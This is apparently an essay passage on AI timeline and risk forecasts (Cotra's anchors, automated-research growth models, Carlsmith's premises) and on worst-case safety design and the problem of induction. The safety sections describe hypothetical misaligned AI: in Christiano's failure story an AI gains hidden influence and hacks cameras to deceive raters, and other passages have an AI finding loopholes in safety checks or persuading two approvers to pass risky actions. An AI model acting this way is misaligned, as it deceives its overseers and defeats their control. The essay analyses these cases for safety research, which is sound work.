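Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the forecast depends on the weights. If we add the weights from the top of the table, the total passes 50% at the medium network. If we moved that anchor's 30% to the long network, the halfway point would rise from 3 × 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations, and we would reach it about four and a half years later at the slower growth rate. Cotra expected growth to level off, so her dates were later than those in the table. She gave transformative AI about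 an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

Comparing the models of 2026 with the anchors requires adjusting for improvements in algorithms since 2020. Most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020, that is equivalent to at most 7 × 10²⁸ operations in 2020 terms. Such a model could have passed the lifetime anchor but would still need more than a thousand times as many operations to reach the next one.

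### Kidneys, leaves and image classifiers

Several of Cotra's inputs came from outside AI. She assumed that spending on a training run would not exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP, citing megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also guessed that an artificial system would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays a reader's point that this estimate drew on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, as well as on the efficiency of a computer chip. The reader objected that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, regardless of the state of AI.

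| Input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Computation done by brains and by evolution | Biology |
| Efficiency compared with a brain | Mostly machines and organs outside AI |
| Price of computing | Measured trend in chips, with a judged limit |
| Ceiling on spending | Past megaprojects |
| Improvement in algorithms | Measured on image classifiers, then lowered by judgment |
| Weights on the anchors | Judgment |

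The input that hurt the forecast most was measured on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports John Crox's comparison of the forecast with later data. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on general ability. Progress at the frontier was faster than on the old benchmark, where researchers had already found the easy improvements. So an input can pass the removal test and still be wrong, because results from one AI task may not carry over to another.

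Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. In the table, that change shifts the date for the medium network by ten years, more than switching to the long network does. Nostalgebraist had complained that the elaborate model really depended on one or two inputs, and noted that little research supported its figure for algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors altogether and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such approach has appeared, and that correcting the growth rates would have given a forecast that looks good six years later.

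Another defense is that the anchors were only meant to bound the date. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting bounds. But the bounds have the same weakness as a date estimate, because the evolution anchor is an upper bound only if engineers can search at least as efficiently as evolution did, and nothing about brains establishes that.

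### Models in which AI does AI research

Cotra's model had no term for AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson added one in his 2023 compute-centric model, and Epoch AI's GATE works similarly, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Both models take the computation needed for AGI from the biological anchors and divide research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI automates more of these tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. An important input is how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them.

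With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in about 2040, and with GATE's median settings, the date is 2034. Newer data on computing and algorithms moves Davidson's date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on measurements of AI instead of the brain. Its model first predicts when AI will automate all of a company's coding. The next stage is the automation of research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the final stage, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. The first version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate when coding would be automated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternative methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

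The last of these has a simple version with three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The speedup minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for full automation.

The 20-fold threshold is a judgment, and even the present speedup is uncertain. A METR study found a 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold speedup, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of 4-fold in a survey. With the other two inputs unchanged, a present speedup of 1.04-fold gives a date in spring 2030, and 4-fold gives September 2027.

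### When progress speeds itself up

What happens after AI takes over the research depends on whether better software makes further improvement faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. A standard equation from growth economics is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^φ · *R*^λ.

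The exponent φ measures how past progress affects new progress, and it is lower when the easy ideas are used up. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips, so *R* = *cA* for some constant *c*. Substituting this and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

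(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *c*^λ · *A*^(φ + λ − 1).

If φ + λ is less than 1, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If it equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is greater than 1, each doubling of *A* is faster than the last by a constant factor, and *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. Real software would hit some limit first, but progress could be extremely fast until then.

We can estimate the exponents from a period in which software and research effort both grew steadily. The growth rate stays constant only if (1 − φ) times the growth rate of *A* equals λ times the growth rate of *R*. So the ratio of the two growth rates is

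*r* = λ/(1 − φ),

and as long as φ is below 1, φ + λ exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles.

The best-known estimates of *r* come from other industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort had grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s and productivity by about 1.4%, so *r* is about 0.32. For computer chips, research effort grew by 6.8% a year and the number of transistors per chip by about 35%, so *r* is about 5.

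In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a median of 1.2. They based these values mainly on how quickly AI has become more efficient at reaching the same performance. The table shows what each value implies if λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

| Source of *r* | *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for five doublings |
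|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.32 | 4.3 times as long as the last | 220 years |
| AI software, low | 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 49 years |
| AI software, median | 1.2 | 89% as long | 2 years |
| AI software, high | 3.6 | 61% as long | 14 months |
| Computer chips | 5 | 57% as long | 13 months |

If we take *r* from the whole economy, an explosion of software progress looks impossible, but if we take it from chips, it looks nearly certain. Both conclusions assume that AI resembles the source of the estimate, and the economy and the chip industry can't both be the right model. Estimates from AI itself don't need that assumption, but they fall on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from them whether progress would speed up or slow down. They also describe a period when people did the research and companies were adding chips, so to apply them to automated research, we have to assume that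 the returns stay the same.

### Work that AI can't speed up

The derivation assumed that research effort rises in proportion to *A*. That fails if researchers also need something AI can't multiply, such as chips for running experiments. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose AI multiplies the work of thinking and programming by *L*, the rest of the research stays fixed at 1, and the two are equally important. A common formula for the overall speedup is

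(½*L*^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with half the work sped up, so the total can never more than double. When σ is 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula is undefined, but its limit is the square root of *L*, which has no ceiling.

| Elasticity | Highest possible speedup | *L* needed to double progress | *L* needed to triple it |
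|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
| 0.8 | 16 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 1 | none | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | none | 3.3 | 6.1 |

Elasticity also changes the condition for runaway growth. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a fixed supply of chips, research effort grows only as the square root of *A*. The condition becomes φ + λ/2 > 1, so *r* must exceed 2 instead of 1. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort eventually reaches its ceiling, and runaway growth is impossible for any φ below 1.

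Economists have mostly studied how easily machines replace workers across whole industries. In a 2008 survey, Robert Chirinko put this elasticity of substitution between 0.4 and 0.6. Applying that range to AI research would give a possible speedup of roughly twofold, but that figure would reflect how factories worked rather than how AI research does. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu instead used data from AI companies to estimate the elasticity between researchers and computing power. They found it was about 2.6 in one version of their analysis and about zero in a version that allowed for the growing size of the leading models. Using data from AI companies therefore widens the range of possible speedups.

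Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes the Cobb-Douglas case. She starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Computing power also contributes to that improvement but isn't growing faster, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Squaring this gives a four- to ninefold speedup in researchers' work. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so she raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

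The agreement gives the assumption some support, but people may be poor judges of how much AI helps them. The table suggests another check, because an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights is impossible if AI has more than doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.4, an elasticity of 0.5 is possible again.

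### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs are empirical and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model for having 33 parameters, compared with 8 in the simpler one. Changing a single parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

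The modelers reply in general that a forecaster who uses intuition makes just as many guesses but doesn't write them down, whereas anyone can change the numbers in a published model. They have also responded to the specific complaint. By August they preferred the method based on programmers' speed, partly because people disagreed so much about that parameter.

Changes to a model have sometimes moved forecasts more than new facts have. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for full coding automation by three to five years, mostly because it had changed how it modeled AI's help with research. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. In August, the three authors arrived at very different forecasts using the same model.

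| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Each forecaster chose his own inputs and then adjusted the result. Lifland, for example, moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages.

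The AI Futures Project found it mildly encouraging that its three ways of setting the date for coding gave similar answers. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. The project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

METR's report on Anthropic then allowed an unusually quick test of the model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the report a 1.7-fold speedup in AI progress. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When the team kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers became February 2027. The date was later when they also required a 1.2-fold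 speedup in May. They all now expect such AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, but they reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

Keeping only the modeled futures that match a surprising event is a reasonable way to learn from it if the model has the right structure. If the surprise came from a mistake in the structure, the remaining futures contain the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups stress-test such models as thoroughly as scientists test climate models.

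### Multiplying premises

Some models estimate a risk instead of a date. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that plans strategically and has advanced skills becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
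| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. They are Carlsmith's judgments, not measured frequencies. For the first, he drew partly on Cotra's biological anchors, so a small part of the risk estimate depends on comparisons between human technology and biological counterparts such as kidneys and leaves. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

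Critics object that splitting an argument into many steps tends to produce a low overall probability, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%. Six steps at 80% each multiply to about 26%. Nate Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave the same premises much higher probabilities, which multiply to about 77%. Splitting the argument lets readers see which premises Carlsmith and Soares disagree about, though it doesn't settle who is right.

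### Replacing borrowed inputs with ranges

If we replace every borrowed input with a range that includes all the values above, the biological anchors put the necessary computation between 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ operations, which the simplified calculation reaches between 2025 and 2052. With *r* between 0.32 and 5, five doublings of software after full automation could take from 13 months to 220 years, and a low enough elasticity could prevent those doublings. If each of Carlsmith's premises could have a probability from 10% to 90%, their product could be anything from one in a million to 53%.

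Averaging over the ranges doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the premises are connected, which is also a matter of judgment. If each of the six premises is equally likely to deserve a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the others, the average risk is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If one underlying fact about AI settles them together, so that all six are equally likely to deserve 10% or 90%, the average is 27%.

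Forecasts of the near future lose much less, because they depend mostly on measurements of AI. The simple model of programmers' speed uses no data from other industries, and its date ranged only from September 2027 to spring 2030 across the present speedups considered above. That range still assumes that the five-month doubling time continues and that a 20-fold speedup is the right threshold. Forecasts of what happens after automation depend much more on returns and elasticity, and Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less there. Middle rejection also rules out using the measurements of programmers' speed. We could still use the equations to work out what follows from a given *r* and σ, but we couldn't determine their values from anything measured before advanced AI exists.

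## Designing for the worst case

Worst-case design means looking for an AI design that is acceptable in every case on a list of possible cases. We can do this even if we can't predict how fast AI will improve or what goals it will have. Similarly, an electrician who doesn't know what a tenant will plug in can fit a fuse that cuts off any dangerous current, but does need to know that the fuse works.

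### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose a developer can give an AI light or heavy safeguards, and the AI either is or isn't safe by default. The numbers measure how good or bad each result would be.

| | AI is safe by default | AI is not safe by default |
|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | +10 | −100 |
| Heavy safeguards | +6 | −5 |

Maximin compares only the worst results, which are −100 with light safeguards and −5 with heavy ones, so it picks heavy.

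Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a result falls short of the best one available in the same case. Heavy safeguards have a regret of 4 if the AI is safe, and light safeguards have a regret of 95 if it isn't, so the rule again picks heavy safeguards.

A developer who maximizes expected value would pick heavy safeguards only if the chance that the AI is unsafe is above 4/99, or about 4%. A developer who uses maximin or minimax regret would pick them even if that chance were one in a billion.

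Now add a third case, in which delay is disastrous, perhaps because a more reckless developer would finish first.

| | Safe by default | Not safe by default | Delay is disastrous | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | +10 | −100 | +10 | −100 | 95 |
| Heavy safeguards | +6 | −5 | −120 | −120 | 130 |

Both rules now lead to light safeguards because the list has changed, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. By contrast, someone who saw a 10% chance that the AI was unsafe and a 1% chance that delay would be disastrous would still prefer heavy safeguards, which would have an expected value of 3.6, compared with −1 for light safeguards.

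The two rules can also give different answers. If heavy safeguards led to −90 in the third case instead of −120, maximin would select heavy safeguards and minimax regret would select light ones.

A developer might do better to look for another design. Safeguards that people could lift quickly might score +5, −20 and 0 in the three cases. Their worst result would be −20 and their largest regret 15, so they would be the best choice under both rules. Much of the research that uses worst-case thinking is a search for designs like this.

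### Christiano's failure stories

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, describes such a search in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He proposes a training method, then tries to think of a story in which it produces such an AI without contradicting anything he knows about the world. If he finds one, he rejects the method, however unlikely the story is.

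In one proposal, an AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what the cameras would show after any action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses the plan it expects them to rate highest. In Christiano's failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan to gain influence in ways they can't recognize and then hack the cameras, so that the video looks better than any real future could.

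The AI's model of the world would include the fact that someone had hacked the cameras. Christiano and colleagues named the problem of getting an AI to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge". People can reward only answers that they can check, so training the AI to answer questions truthfully may not solve the problem. On the questions people can check, an AI that reports what it knows may give the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers would differ only when the video fooled the person.

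This reasoning passes the removal test, since a story need not resemble any past event to show that a method might fail. But a story can turn out to be impossible. Christiano rejected a method because the AI might simulate the world atom by atom, using no concepts that people could recognize. He then realized that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. A weaker form of the objection still applied, because the AI could use a simpler model that was alien to people.

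Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find such a story, rather than on a proof. Those attempts would be good evidence only if the people making them were good at inventing failure stories, and even then a more capable AI might think of one they had missed.

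### Adversaries and bad luck

People have several reasons for assuming the worst, and *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) argues that AI researchers often confuse them. One reason applies when an AI is trying to get past a safety check. If the check has 1,000 loopholes and developers close 990, a capable AI will probably find one of the other ten, so the developers have gained little.

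The training process, however, isn't designed to produce a dangerous AI. If one in 100 of the models it could produce is dangerous, and each is equally likely, the chance of getting a dangerous one is 1%. The risk therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, not just on whether any exist.

Even without an adversary, many unlikely failures can together make at least one failure likely. If 100 things each have an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Shlegeris also mentions the argument that we should expect the worst because people's plans are usually too optimistic. That argument relies on a reference class of past plans, so someone who rejects precedents can't use it.

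Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that keeps messages private under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one.

This works for eavesdropping because the cases run from easy to hard, and a solution to the hardest also solves the rest. The AI developer's three cases can't be ordered this way, because heavy safeguards are the best option if the AI is unsafe and the worst if delay is disastrous.

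### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should provide a quantitative safety guarantee, because testing can miss serious failures. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI's outputs would affect the world, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

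For an AI that designs DNA sequences, the world model would relate sequences to disease, and the specification would set the highest acceptable risk. The verifier would check each sequence before anyone made it.

Some specifications need no world model. A program that sorts a list can be correct in every possible world. But whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on facts about that person and their situation.

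People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things each person might do and requiring the verifier to check the specification against all of them. This is worst-case design, and the result depends on how long the list is. If the list for other drivers includes swerving into the nearest car at any moment, no self-driving car could be safe in traffic, but if it leaves out something that drivers actually do, the proof doesn't cover that behavior.

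The world model may also be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if *ε* is 0.01% but only about 37% if *ε* is 0.1%, and the proof doesn't establish the value of *ε*.

Critics object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The second reply is weaker because people might not be able to understand the AI's model, as in Christiano's stories.

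*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among its priorities but notes that such world models "remain challenging to construct". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a program on it, which Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that he stopped a funding competition for the program's specialized AI because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon.

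In May 2026 his successor, Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* that the program had moved £18 million from that work to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. The original plan had aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the program is starting with cybersecurity, where verified software has already withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. As AI finds more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

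Critics doubt that the method would work for much beyond software. One of them, responding to Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone would write a specification to stop an AI exploiting human psychology. A critic in the same discussion called it "risible" to claim that people could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. This critic approved of monitoring AI systems while they run, but thought it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring can reveal that it isn't.

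*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds a limit on verification that more computing power can't remove. The limit exists because any fixed set of formal rules can describe only a limited amount of information, and a single case may contain more. Developers may be able to avoid this problem, like the intractable checks in Yao's argument, by building systems simple enough to verify.

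### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that would estimate probabilities without having goals. If a web page contains the sentence "this bridge is safe", the training data would record only that the author wrote it, and the AI would have to judge separately whether the bridge is safe. This is meant to teach the AI to explain what people write instead of imitating their aims. Training would reward it for fitting a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after someone uses its answers.

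A separate guardrail would withhold an answer if the Predictor estimated that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by too much. Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, but small increases might accumulate. If 100 answers each added 0.1 to the log-odds, they would multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require a check on the whole series of answers.

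They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm above a set limit. To estimate how likely training is to produce one, they sort possible Predictors into bands by training score. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

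If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. But if *C* is a billion, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative. The proof is short, but showing that *C* and *R* are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think they are, but acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice.

Their argument treats training as a source of bad luck, not an adversary. They expect *R* to be small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor missed 100 dangerous moments with each of them. If 1% of Predictors would miss any given moment, and the mistakes were independent, the share that missed all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

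The theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent, and they could have a common cause. If 1% of Predictors underestimated this kind of harm everywhere, that 1% would miss all 10,000 moments. Such a broad error should worsen a Predictor's training score, so training would tend to remove it, but we would need evidence of how reliably it did.

Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved eliciting latent knowledge, since the Predictor might encode beliefs it can't express in words. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. But withholding an answer could cause harm if a doctor needs it in an emergency, just as heavy safeguards do when delay is disastrous. They leave such cases for separate analysis.

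### Where the list of cases comes from

Worst-case design doesn't protect against a case that nobody listed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. A proof about software doesn't cover such attacks unless its assumptions include the hardware.

Rejecting precedents leaves more cases to design for, because we use experience to rule cases out. Christiano discards stories that contradict what he knows about machine learning. Under middle rejection, he would have to keep any story he had ruled out only because of how earlier AI systems behaved. Under strong rejection, he would also have to keep stories in which an AI keeps running without electricity.

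The list must also state limits on what an adversary can do. Suppose two employees have to approve every risky action an AI proposes. This protects people only if the AI can't deceive or persuade both of them. If developers believe it can't because human con artists rarely fool two trained employees at once, their design relies on an unstated analogy between the AI and human con artists. But if they assume no limit on the AI's abilities, every design would fail, because the AI could persuade anyone and get around any safeguard.

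Cryptographers state their assumptions about the attacker. A typical guarantee is that a message stays private if the attacker can read everything sent but can't steal the key or quickly solve a certain mathematical problem. Some limits on attackers don't depend on what human attackers have managed. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. By Landauer's limit, an attacker who had a gigawatt of power and erased one bit per key at room temperature would need about 10⁴⁰ years to try them all. A cleverer attacker wouldn't try every key, so the guarantee also depends on the mathematical problem being hard, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

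We can use physics and a measurement of the available hardware to justify assuming a limit on an AI's computing power. We have no comparable law about how persuasive an AI could be. A design that doesn't depend on people resisting persuasion is therefore better justified than one that does, even if both pass every test with human attackers.

### The cost of preparing for the worst

The main practical objection to worst-case design is that it gives up too much value. In the original two-case example, if the AI has only a 1% chance of being unsafe, heavy safeguards have an expected value of 5.9 and light ones 8.9. Developers who accept that loss may also fall behind rivals who don't, and customers may then use the rivals' less careful systems.

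Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers could spread much of the cost over many systems. Suppose thorough testing costs $10 million for every new AI, while verification costs $100 million to develop and then $1 million for each AI. Verification becomes cheaper overall at the twelfth system. The savings depend on the same tools and specifications working for later systems. The critic who asked about human psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work people could verify at all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest beginning with narrow guarantees, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

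Christiano also rejects any method too expensive for its users to stay competitive. He notes that it matters a great deal whether a safe method costs 1.01 times as much as an unsafe one or 101 times as much, and that developers would have to find out by experiment. In the two-case example, if heavy safeguards lowered the payoff from a safe AI only from 10 to 9.99, they would be worth having as long as the chance of an unsafe AI was above about 1 in 9,500. People who disagree widely about the danger could then agree on the safeguards, but if the safeguards lowered the payoff much more, people would again have to argue about how likely the danger is.

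## Whether rejecting all precedents leads to skepticism about induction

Nearly everyone relies on experience. Even people who design for the worst case use it to rule out impossible cases. This is a problem for anyone who rejects precedents. Suppose someone says that no past case is evidence about advanced AI because advanced AI will differ from all of them. Tomorrow will also differ from every past day, if only in its date, so by the same reasoning we couldn't expect the sun to rise or bread to nourish us.

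Every new case differs from past ones in some way, so if any difference made past cases useless, nobody could learn from experience. Philosophers call this kind of learning induction, which means inferring a conclusion that the evidence doesn't guarantee. A person who rejects precedents could reply that AI differs from past cases in ways that affect the outcome, whereas the date doesn't affect whether bread is nourishing. That is a better argument, but people learned from experience that the date doesn't affect bread, and they also need experience to judge which differences matter for AI.

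### Hume's circle

David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748, available at Hume Texts Online) divides what people reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas, such as three times five equalling half of thirty, hold whatever the world is like. Whether the sun will rise tomorrow is a matter of fact. We can imagine without contradiction that it won't, so logic alone can't rule that out.

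Experience can't rule it out either unless we assume that the future will resemble the past. It is circular to defend that assumption by pointing out that it has always held so far, because its past success is evidence that it will hold tomorrow only if the future resembles the past.

In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of the problem with circular justification. A psychic predicts the future with a crystal ball. When someone asks whether the method is reliable, the psychic consults the ball and says that it is. If a method could justify itself, crystal gazing would be as well justified as science.

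Hans Reichenbach, Salmon's teacher, defended induction on practical grounds. He argued that we can't show it will work, but if any method of prediction works, induction will, so we lose nothing by using it. Norton compares this to a drowning man clutching at straws. The defense also gives little help with AI, because a person who accepts it still has to decide whether to base predictions on chimpanzees, computer chips or chatbots.

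### Goodman's "grue" and the doubling of time horizons

Even if we assume that the future resembles the past, we have to say in what respect. Goodman illustrates this with an invented color, grue. An object is grue if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue. We could therefore expect later emeralds to resemble the earlier ones by being green or by being grue, and if they are grue, they will be blue.

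We can do the same to METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every seven months since 2019. Let us say that a quantity "doublats" if it doubles every seven months until the end of 2026 and then stays constant. The measurements up to December 2026 fit "doubles" and "doublats" equally well. A horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026 would grow to 256 hours over the next 28 months if it doubles, but would stay at 16 hours if it doublats.

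Logic can't settle whether "doubles" or "doublats" is the more natural word. "Doublats" seems artificial because its definition contains a date. But suppose that a quantity "floubles" if it is constant until the end of 2026 and doubles every seven months after that. Someone who grew up with "doublats" and "floubles" would define "doubles" as "doublats until the end of 2026 and floubles from then on", so to them our word would be the one with a date in its definition.

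Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more predictions. "Doubling" is well entrenched too, but largely because people have applied it to money, populations and computer chips. Someone who rejects precedents from outside AI can't use that record to decide how AI trends will continue.

They can still ask for a reason to expect a break in the trend. Nobody has suggested anything that would stop AI progress at midnight on December 31, 2026. But a shortage of money or data could slow it, so a forecast that the trend will change isn't always contrived.

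### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem leads to a similar conclusion by averaging over every possible pattern. Suppose three AI models take a test one after another, and each passes (P) or fails (F). One forecaster always predicts that the next model will get the same result as the last, and another always predicts the opposite. Both forecasters predict the results of the second and third models.

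| Results | Correct predictions of "same" | Correct predictions of "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| PPP, FFF | 2 | 0 |
| PPF, PFF, FFP, FPP | 1 | 1 |
| PFP, FPF | 0 | 2 |

Over the eight sequences, both forecasters average one correct prediction out of two. Any other method would do equally well, because whatever has happened so far, half of the remaining sequences continue with a pass and half with a fail. David Wolpert proved more generally in 1996 that every method of learning does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, if we average over all possible patterns with equal weight.

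The equal weights are only one possible ignorance prior. Laplace's rule spreads probability evenly over the unknown chance of a pass instead of over the sequences. That gives PPP a probability of 1/4 and PPF a probability of 1/12, so after two passes the chance of a third is 3/4. With equal weights on the sequences, the chance of another pass stays at 1/2 however many models have passed. Treating every sequence as equally likely therefore assumes from the start that earlier results are no evidence about later ones.

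The theorem shows that a method of learning works only if the world suits it, and no proof can establish that the world does. Learning can still succeed in the actual world, where neural networks do learn to tell cats from dogs. But anyone who makes predictions has to assume without proof that the world suits their method, whether they use precedents or reject them.

### What each strength of rejection gives up

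Weak rejection doesn't lead to general skepticism, because it still allows inferences from physics and AI's own record. But a weak rejecter needs a specific reason to discard the other cases, such as that people choose what an AI is trained on, while nobody chose what early humans wanted. AI's newness isn't enough, because the next AI model will be new too, so the same reason would also rule out AI's own record.

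A middle rejecter has to explain why even earlier AI systems are no guide. They might say that a system able to take over its own development would face pressures that no earlier system faced. Even if that is right, it gives no reason to doubt that the system will need electricity, so middle rejection need not lead to skepticism either.

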